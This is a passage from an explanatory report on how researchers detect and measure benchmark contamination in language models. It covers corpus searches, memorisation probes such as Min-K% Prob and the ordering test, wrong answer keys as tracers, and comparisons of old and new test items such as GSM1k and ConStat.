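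With the best settings, the effects were much larger than developers had reported. In the Llama 1 corpus, 8 of the 13 benchmarks had more than half their items contaminated on average. For the 65-billion-parameter model, the estimated performance gain (EPG) was about 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It was 10 points or more on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pile contained less contamination, and the gains for the Pythia models were roughly 2 to 8 points.

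The Llama models generally gained more than the Pythia models for each percentage point of contamination. Larger models gained more than smaller ones in about half of the combinations of model family and benchmark, including Llama 1 on MMLU, MATH and HumanEval. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, the smaller Llama models gained more, probably because the larger ones already did well on the clean items and had less room to improve.

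The effect of contamination is hard to tell apart from ordinary differences in ability. One GSM8K problem asks about the wheels needed for 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest text in the Llama 1 corpus mentions 73 motorcycles but a different number of cars. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the problem, and Singh and colleagues think the match was probably a real case of contamination. But larger models solve more arithmetic problems anyway, and the matching phrase does not reveal the answer.

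#### Choosing a threshold by its effect

Choosing a threshold by its effect on scores makes sense because nobody has a list of truly contaminated items to check a metric against, and because people who use benchmark scores mostly care about contamination that distorts them. It also helps to exclude matches on stock phrases. In maths problems, a threshold of zero flags items for sharing snippets like "a mosaic with chips of", and moving those items back into the clean group raises the estimated gain.

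Easy items raise the EPG in the same way as exposed ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and the HumanEval results suggest that it matters in practice. Longest-match gave a significant gain on HumanEval for all three Pythia models, but these models were trained on the Pile, whose text dates from 2020 at the latest, and OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021. The Pile may well contain older exercises that resemble the HumanEval problems. The simplest problems also probably use the most common phrases, so a search for matching phrases picks out easy problems.

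Trying many thresholds and keeping the best also favours lucky results, because some threshold would produce a gap by chance even if no model had seen any of the items. Singh and colleagues partly address this by plotting the EPG against the share of items flagged at every threshold, which shows whether the gain builds up steadily or depends on a single threshold.

ConTAM also cannot show that exposure had no effect, because it treats flagged items that do not raise the score as false alarms. Up to about half the items in COPA and SIQA, two commonsense benchmarks, had matches in the corpora without any measurable gain. Some of those items could be real copies that did not improve the models' scores. The method also fails when almost every item is flagged, because too few clean items remain for comparison.

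### Searching whole web crawls

More recent tools let people outside the large developers search corpora of this size. Infini-gram mini, a search engine by Xu and colleagues, stores text in a compressed index 44% the size of the original, whereas earlier indexes were several times larger than the text. It can count a phrase's occurrences across trillions of characters within seconds, and anyone can use it through a website.

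Xu and colleagues took up to 1,000 test items from each benchmark and searched the corpus for every 50-character stretch of the question that began at the start of a word. They called an item dirty if at least 80% of these stretches occurred somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for some of the benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection from about a decade of web crawls, and the last two columns each cover a single, unfiltered crawl from early 2025.

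| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
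| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rate for SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between two crawls made weeks apart, so a benchmark's contamination rate can differ between models. Percentages can also be misleading for small benchmarks, such as AIME 2024, where 10% is three questions out of 30.

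Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching text contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% had the correct answer in exactly the benchmark's form. In the first 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30.2% had the question without the answer. Most of the GSM8K matches came from a dataset built to test whether models can spot mistakes, which pairs the questions with deliberately wrong solutions. A model trained on that dataset has been exposed to GSM8K but could do worse on it as a result. False alarms made up about 1% to 3% of the dirty items and typically involved very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

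These rates are far below those from ConTAM, even for the same corpus. Singh and colleagues report substantial contamination of HumanEval and Big Bench Hard in the Pile, while Xu and colleagues found no dirty items from either benchmark. The main reason is the threshold, since ConTAM flags an item from these two benchmarks once its contamination score passes a value between 0.04 and 0.12, depending on the model. A match under the 80% rule is much better evidence that the corpus contains the item itself, but the rule misses heavily edited copies.

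Audits also differ in what they count. Developers often report the share of *training documents* that match a benchmark, which is nearly always tiny, but the share of test items affected is more useful for judging a score. *FLUX* (2026) reports matches in 243 of the about 62 million documents in its training corpus and calls the rate negligible. Those documents overlapped with 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. If all 322 were from the MMLU test set, which has about 14,000 questions, they would make up about 2.3% of it.

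### Closed corpora, reworded copies and cause

When developers keep a model's training text private, outsiders can search only a substitute. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a search of web text from 2017 to 2020 as a substitute for Llama 2's training data. The search flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag items and 8.7% of MMLU items, compared with the 8.4% and 11% that Meta found in the actual corpus. These results are encouraging, but Meta had trained Llama 2 on publicly available text. A web search would be much less informative for a model trained on licensed books or on text that the developer had generated with AI.

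Even with full access to a corpus, n-gram matching misses copies of test items that use different words. Developers who use it to delete test items from training data have the same problem, and *K2-Horizon* states that its search will not find a paraphrased or translated item. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that web text had 841 documents per billion tokens that shared a 10-gram with a test item, while versions rephrased by AI models had 735 on average. The paper presents this as a reduction in contamination, but rephrasing breaks up 10-grams whether or not it removes the substance of a question, so the true reduction could be smaller.

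*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer search engine that can find some of these edited copies. The engine represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so a search for one phrase also returns phrases with similar words. The number of possible variants grows very quickly with the length of the phrase, so the engine builds them up word by word and drops any that do not occur in the corpus. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, and Yoneda and colleagues report that it found contamination that exact searches had missed.

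This kind of search would catch a copy of the tank problem that replaced water with oil. It would probably miss a thorough rewrite, though, because it depends on word order. It can also match similar wording that changes the answer. For example, it counts "bronze medals" as a fairly close match for "gold medal", which wouldn't help with a question about who won the gold. Searches that compare the meaning of whole passages can find more of these rewrites, but they also return more doubtful matches.

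Finding a copy also does not show whether it raised the score. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting training data, found that its model did about as well on the items that were not dirty as on the full benchmarks. Many items in SQuAD and in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were dirty, yet the model did slightly better on the rest. As with DROP, this may be partly because these benchmarks take their passages from the web, so a match need not include the question. If the dirty items were harder, that could also hide a benefit from the copies, as with GPT-4 and the MKSAP questions.

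Retraining the model without the matching documents would give a clearer answer. But Singh and colleagues point out that the effect may depend on model size, so results from small models, which are cheaper to retrain, might not carry over to large ones.

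## Studies that look for signs of memory in a model's output

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training corpus can still study its output. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training corpus.

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training corpus. Some methods need only the text that the model writes. Others also need the probabilities it assigns to tokens, which are unavailable for most closed models, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*. Every method also relies on an assumption about how memory will show. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, sorted their assumptions into eight kinds and concluded that six can fail.

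### Completing a test item from its opening words

The simplest probe shows a model part of a test item and checks whether the model can finish it. OpenAI has used related probes on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A typical version has five steps.

1. Cut the item after, say, 60% of its words.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, with no instructions.
3. Let the model continue, always taking the most likely next token.
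4. Compare the continuation with the real ending.
5. Repeat with items published after the training cutoff, as a comparison.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this probe on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then answered it correctly. Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different question, about divisors. The table shows how often two models reproduced the ending exactly.

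| Benchmark | Model | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% | 54.6% | 65.8% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.6% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The Qwen model's results on MATH-500 are hard to explain without exposure, since it could not do the same with newer problems. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. But an ordinary test shows a model the whole problem, and a model good at maths could solve many of these without remembering them. The probe is therefore strong evidence of exposure, but it gives little indication of how much the score was inflated.

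The last column of the table points to a flaw in this method, because some endings are easy to guess. Llama 3.1-8B came out before the AIME 2025 contest, yet it completed three of the 30 problems (10%) when given 80% of the text.

The tank problem from earlier shows how this happens. Cut at 60%, it stops after "drains at 12 litres a minute", and the model has to produce "After how many minutes is it a quarter full?" A model that had never seen the problem might well write "After how many minutes is it half full?" This fails an exact comparison, but many testers use ROUGE-L, a looser measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Seven of the original question's nine words match, which gives a score of about 0.78.

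*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often such guesses cause false alarms. Anand gave seven open-weight models 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 and flagged any continuation with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75.

| Share of the problem shown | Flagged by exact match | Flagged by ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems. But when Anand counted only the 2026 problems, which are newer than every model, exact match still flagged 6.2% at the 80% cut. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the 80% cut.

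The number of remaining words matters on MATH-500 too. At a 60% cut, ROUGE-L flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left and on 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand had expected stock phrases to explain at least 30% of the flags, but they explained only 21%. More often, the ending of a particular problem could be predicted from its beginning.

His remedy is to count a flag only if models from other families do badly on the same item. This cut the flag rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family to 1.6% or less. The finding that Qwen2.5 models had memorised part of MATH-500 therefore holds under a stricter test. But the remedy would also discard correct flags on items that several families have memorised, which is most likely to happen with the most widely copied benchmarks.

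A model that fails to complete an item may still have been trained on it. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models showed almost no recall, although they were built from Qwen2.5-Math models, which the probe flags heavily. Anand cannot tell whether they lost the benefit of the exposure or only the ability to recite the items. He also checked the flags on Olmo 3 against a filtered web corpus and the corpus of its predecessor. The probe flagged one of the 28 problems whose text appeared in the web corpus, and 16 of the 163 whose text appeared in neither. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which models recited text only after repeated exposure, so the probe may miss an item that appeared only a few times in the training data.

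### Min-K% Prob

A model that cannot recite a text can still have a weaker memory of it. The model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training on a text raises the probabilities of that text's tokens. Testers use the logarithms of these probabilities, which are negative and get closer to zero as a token becomes more likely.

Averaging over the whole text is a crude test, because most words in any text are easy to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text will contain a few words that surprise the model, while a familiar one will contain fewer. Their method, Min-K% Prob, takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

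Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

E is the number of selected tokens, and the sum covers only those tokens. In trials on a separate set of texts, k = 20 worked best.

The first ten words of the tank problem are "A tank holds 240 litres of water and drains at". If each word counts as one token and k is 20, the method uses the two least likely words, probably "240" and "drains". The probabilities below are invented.

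| | Probability of "240" | Probability of "drains" | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that has not seen the problem | 0.01 | 0.02 | −4.26 |
| Model that has seen it | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.95 |

A tester who set the threshold at −2.5 would flag only the second model. In practice, the scores of seen and unseen texts overlap, so researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

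Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia articles about events. They used 394 old articles, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 created from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a simpler measure that uses every token. The researchers also trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on text that contained 200 items from each of four benchmarks. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.86 for telling these items from others in the same benchmarks, though the AUC for the simpler measure was 0.84.

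The second experiment is better evidence that the method detects memory. Old and new Wikipedia articles differ in their subjects and vocabulary, so a model may predict the new ones less well because they describe events absent from its training data. The items in the second experiment came from the same benchmarks and differed only in whether the model had trained on them. However, the training corpus had only 27 million tokens, and the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the model. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the AUC for BoolQ from 0.91 to 0.64.

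Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pre-training data from real models, Pythia and OLMo-2, whose corpora are public. They drew the seen and unseen texts at random from the same sources. Versions of Min-K% Prob and most of the other measures scored between about 0.49 and 0.54. The researchers suspect that pre-training mostly teaches a model what a kind of text is like and leaves little memory of individual documents.

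They then took the seen texts from one source and the unseen texts from another. The AUC was high when the seen texts came from the more predictable source and low when they came from the less predictable one. The scores reflected how predictable each source was, whether or not the model had trained on it. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same weakness on a smaller scale. Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text as seen when it is made of common words, as simple test questions often are.

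Despite these results, the method could still work on some benchmarks. Pythia and OLMo-2 were trained on only about one and a half to two passes over their data, whereas a popular test item may appear in many places. Fu and colleagues also found much stronger signals from fine-tuning, a form of post-training on a smaller dataset. A measure based on all of the first 200 tokens had an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset, but only 0.59 on another. A later refinement, Min-K%++, compares each token's probability with those of the other possible tokens. *Gap-K%* (2026) still describes both methods as state of the art.

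### The ordering test

A low Min-K% score can mean that a text is unfamiliar or merely that it is hard to predict. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the same test items in different orders. Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to other orders, it was probably trained on the file.

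The tester joins all the items into one long text in the published order and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The next step is to shuffle the items and do the same again, many times. If m is the number of shuffles,

p = (number of shuffles more likely than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of them. Then p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 1/100. If four shuffles had been more likely than the published order, p would be 5/100.

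For a model that has never seen the file, the published order is one of 100 random orders, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. A tester who flags a model only when p is 0.01 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 1% of clean cases. This holds however hard the questions are and however good the model is, because every order contains the same questions. Neither the completion probe nor Min-K% Prob has this guarantee.

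Because the test compares a model's score for the published order of the items with its scores for other orders, it can detect copies of the file but not paraphrases, translations or scattered quotations. Training on every item separately, in forum posts or in a shuffled dataset, would make each item more likely wherever it appeared and so raise the score of every order alike. The published order will score higher only if the model has learned which item follows which, so that the end of item 41 makes the opening words of item 42 more likely.

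With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.01, however well the model has memorised the file. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks of neighbouring items, using 50 blocks in most of their tests. They shuffle the items within each block and record how much higher the published order scores than the average shuffle. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across all blocks is above zero. This makes the guarantee against false alarms only approximate, but allows p to be far smaller.

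The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, to find out how many copies of a test set the training data must contain for their method to detect it.

| Copies of each test set | Test sets planted | Detected (p below 0.05) | Range of p in the block version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.156 to 0.478 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
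| 50 or 100 | 4 | 4 | Too small for the software to represent |

In a second experiment, the test began to detect some sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight benchmarks. The clearest result was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (p = 0.001). They call this result borderline, because they ran about 30 tests and would expect a few low p-values by chance. The results for Llama 2 on MMLU suggested mild contamination (p = 0.014). Meta's own search found many MMLU items in the corpus. The two findings are consistent, because web pages that quote single questions would not teach a model the order of the questions.

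The guarantee also fails if the published order is meaningful. A file may sort its questions by topic or place near-duplicates together, and even a model that never saw the file could then assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 MMLU test files had this problem and excluded them. They also ran the tests on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and got no false alarms on the other seven benchmarks. Benchmark authors could solve the problem by shuffling their questions before publication and stating that they did.

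### Signals after post-training

Developers rarely publish the worked solutions they use in post-training. A tester has the question and the final answer but not the text the model trained on, so the tester must examine the model's responses.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model, including solutions to half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks. The detectors had to distinguish the questions used in training from those left out. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.75, while a method that looks for verbatim recall averaged only 0.53. The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems from outside the benchmarks. The AUC for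 Min-K% Prob fell to 0.61.

The score inflation did not fall as far. Before reinforcement learning, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, 8.8 points above a model that had the same training without the test items. After both models had reinforcement learning, the gap was 5.0 points. The paper puts the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but that figure compares the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A weak detector signal is therefore poor evidence that the inflation has gone.

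The signals were weaker still when the test items appeared in the last stage of training. Four reasoning models gained between 3 and 12 points on average, while Min-K% Prob scored between 0.55 and 0.62. The models had become more confident on both the half of each benchmark they had trained on and the unseen half, which left little difference to detect. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to solve that kind of problem, but the published averages combine the two halves, so they don't show how much.

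Test items can also enter a model's training through reinforcement learning. Pre-training directly raises the probability of the given text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the final answer is right, so nothing directly raises the probability of a fixed text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Min-K% Prob and two similar methods did no better than guessing at detecting this contamination, with average AUCs of 0.42 to 0.53.

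| How the models met the texts | AUC of Min-K% Prob | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items in a small added corpus | 0.86 | Shi and colleagues |
| Ordinary pre-training documents | 0.49 to 0.54 | Fu and colleagues |
| Benchmark items with worked solutions | 0.75 | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.61 | Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Benchmark items with worked solutions, in the last stage | 0.55 to 0.62 | Wang, Li and colleagues |
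| Benchmark items in reinforcement learning only | 0.42 and 0.49 | Tao and colleagues |

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's behaviour until it solves a rewarded problem in nearly the same way each time. Tao and colleagues looked for this sign with a three-step method called Self-Critique.

1. The model solves the problem, and the tester records its uncertainty at each token. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. It is near zero when the model is almost sure what comes next.
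2. The model sees its own solution and has to produce a different one. The tester records the entropies again.
3. The tester compares the two lists of entropies with cosine similarity, which is high when they rise and fall in the same places. The result is multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, so solutions of 400 and 500 tokens would have their similarity cut by a fifth.

A high score means the model stayed on its old path even when prompted to leave it, which suggests it trained on the problem. The average AUC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for another, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing methods. With an AUC of 0.70, an unseen problem still outranks a seen one 30% of the time. Two of the four benchmarks had only 30 problems each, so their results are uncertain.

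It is unclear how much this kind of exposure affects scores. When Wang, Li and colleagues added test items only at the reinforcement learning stage, they found no significant inflation. But their runs were much shorter than those used to train leading reasoning models, and longer training could have a larger effect.

### Wrong answer keys as a tracer

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can help to separate memory from reasoning. The right answer to the tank problem is 15 minutes. If the published key said 17, a model that answered 17 would probably have memorised the key, because working through the problem gives no reason to choose that number. If the key said 20, a matching answer would be much weaker evidence of memorisation, because the tank takes 20 minutes to empty completely and a model could easily make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

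Multiple-choice tests make it more likely that a model will repeat an error by coincidence, because there are only a few wrong options and some are more tempting than others. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. One repeated error is therefore weak evidence of memory. A tester needs many questions with wrong answer keys, and an estimate of how often a model that had not seen the benchmark would choose the same options.

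In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared the answers of 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

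On these questions, none of the models repeated the key, which is some evidence that their answers there did not come from a memorised key. It does not show whether they had memorised other parts of MMLU, because Yue and Vance picked these questions on the basis that all 12 models disagreed with the key. Any question on which even one model recited a wrong key would have been left off the list, so the list cannot show how common such cases are in the rest of the benchmark.

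The questions that the selection left out are more useful for detecting memorisation. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected the keys to 85 questions in the comparison, but the 12 models all agreed on an answer other than the original key for only 34 of them. On each of the other 51, at least one model chose the original wrong key or disagreed with the rest. A test for memorisation would count how often each model chose the original wrong key across all 85 questions, and compare that with how often it chose equally tempting wrong options elsewhere. EconoTimes does not report such a count. Even this test could not detect memorisation on the thousands of questions with correct keys, because a model that remembers the answer and a model that works it out give the same response.

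Another way to avoid the selection problem is to check questions on which the models *agree* with the key. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on medical questions, included a small check of this kind. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed 60 random questions that all 12 models had answered correctly according to the key and found no faulty keys. If the models had often been reciting the same wrong keys, the review should have turned up some. But finding none in a sample of 60 is compatible with a true rate of faulty keys of up to about 5%, and the auditor could have memorised the same keys as the models.

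## Studies that compare scores on old and new test items

A memorised answer helps a model on an old test item but not on a new one of the same kind. Researchers therefore write or collect new items that are as hard as the old ones and test many models on both sets. If a model scores lower on the new items and nothing else explains the drop, researchers interpret the drop as score inflation. The method works on closed models because the tester needs only their answers.

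The estimate is a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on old items − accuracy on new items

Its standard error shows how much the gap could vary merely because of which items ended up in each set. If *a* and *b* are the two accuracies, written as proportions, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of items,

standard error = √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m]

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 old items right and 740 of 1,000 new ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26/1,000), or about 1.9 points, so the z-score is 3.2 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 points. With only 30 items in each set, as in some maths contests, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

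A larger sample does not correct for a difference in difficulty between the old and new items. If the new items in this example are 4 points harder for a model that has seen neither set, the inflation is only 2 points. Most disputes about these studies are over how well the two sets match.

### GSM1k

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, soon became a standard test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, puts the problems at roughly the level of a fifth-grade maths exam.

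Annotators, who were not allowed to use chatbots, each looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. The researchers chose those numbers to follow the distribution in GSM8K. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped about a third of the 2,108 drafts because the answers disagreed. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, which are harder for models, so the researchers discarded more problems until the answers in the two sets were about as large.

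They then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem identified the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, fourteen other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence, though, because its largest version solved less than 1% of either set, too few to show much difference.

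Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models between April and July 2024. Of these, 17 scored more than two standard errors lower on the new problems than on the old ones. The table shows a selection (some gaps differ by 0.1 because of rounding).

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
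| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | −2.5 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop on GSM1k. Several scored higher on it, so GSM1k may be slightly easier, and the annotators' timed results are also weak evidence of this. If it is easier, the gaps between the two scores understate how much the GSM8K scores are inflated.

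The gap for an individual model also depended on the prompt. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. When the researchers used examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format, the gap fell from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, but rose from 0.5 to 3.5 for an earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and from −3.1 to 6.4 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The broad pattern across model families held, but the prompt could easily account for a gap of 3 or 4 points in a single model.

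#### How the drop related to memory

To see whether the gaps came from exposure, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, averaged over its characters. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues report a figure of 0.36 for this relationship, but describe it as a rank correlation in one place and as the square of one in another, which would make the correlation 0.6. Either way, most of the variation in the gaps has some other source.

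Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test set a comparatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data in which individual solution steps were graded, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data contained the correct chains of reasoning but not the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the test set a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training corpus, yet the models had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a developer can inflate a score by choosing among versions of a model according to their GSM8K results, even if no version was trained on the test set.

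The leading models may show no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models had become good enough at arithmetic that remembering a problem gave them no advantage. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflated scores, and they doubt that the company would have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a gap of zero is weak evidence that a model did not see the test problems in training.

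*Excess Separability* (2026) also objects that a gap between scores on GSM8K and GSM1k could equally arise because the two sets are imperfectly matched, because GSM1k is harder in some unmeasured way, or because a model has adapted to the surface style of GSM8K. The paper proposes checking how well surface features alone can distinguish the two sets. If these features do no better than chance, the annotators succeeded in matching the sets.

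### ConStat and the correction for difficulty

Paying people to write new test items is expensive (GSM1k cost about $180,000), and matching the difficulty of the old items exactly may be impossible. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore lets the new items differ in difficulty and uses other models' scores to correct for the difference.

1. Test a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison benchmark.
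2. Sort the scores on each benchmark from lowest to highest, pair the scores that have the same rank, and draw a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Take the score of the model under suspicion on the comparison benchmark and read off the curve what it should score on the original.
4. Subtract this expected score from the actual one. The difference, δ, is the estimated inflation.
5. Repeat the calculation with random resamples of the reference models and the items, to see how much δ varies.

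In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark and 72% on the original, which is harder. Reference models that score 60% on the comparison benchmark score about 37% on the original, so δ is 35 points. Subtracting the model's comparison score from its original score would give 12 points.

The choice of comparison benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can detect. Rephrased versions of the original items expose only models that depend on the exact wording. New items of the same type also expose models that learned the original problems well enough to solve them in any wording. A different benchmark for the same skill can also expose models that have adapted to the original's format, but a model may score lower on it for reasons unrelated to contamination. Phi-2's score on GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 39 points relative to MathQA, but MathQA was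 run as a multiple-choice test with no room for written working, which Dekoninck and colleagues think explains much of the difference.

To validate ConStat, the researchers trained copies of two small models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure how much the training had inflated their scores. With new items of the same type, ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models, and its estimates of the inflation correlated closely with the true values (r² = 0.94). Min-K% Prob detected 71%, even with a threshold tuned on clean items that a real tester would not have.

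Dekoninck and colleagues then tested released models. None of their 20 reference models depended on exact wording, but some did worse than expected on new items. The estimated score inflation was 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 7.6 points for Llama 3 70B on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. For Yi-34B, it was around 6 points on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. For each of the top three models in their size class on a public leaderboard, it was about 7 points on GSM8K. Thousands of models compete on that leaderboard, so some of this inflation may come from developers picking the versions that happened to score best. Comparing scores on old and new items cannot separate this selection from exposure to the test items.

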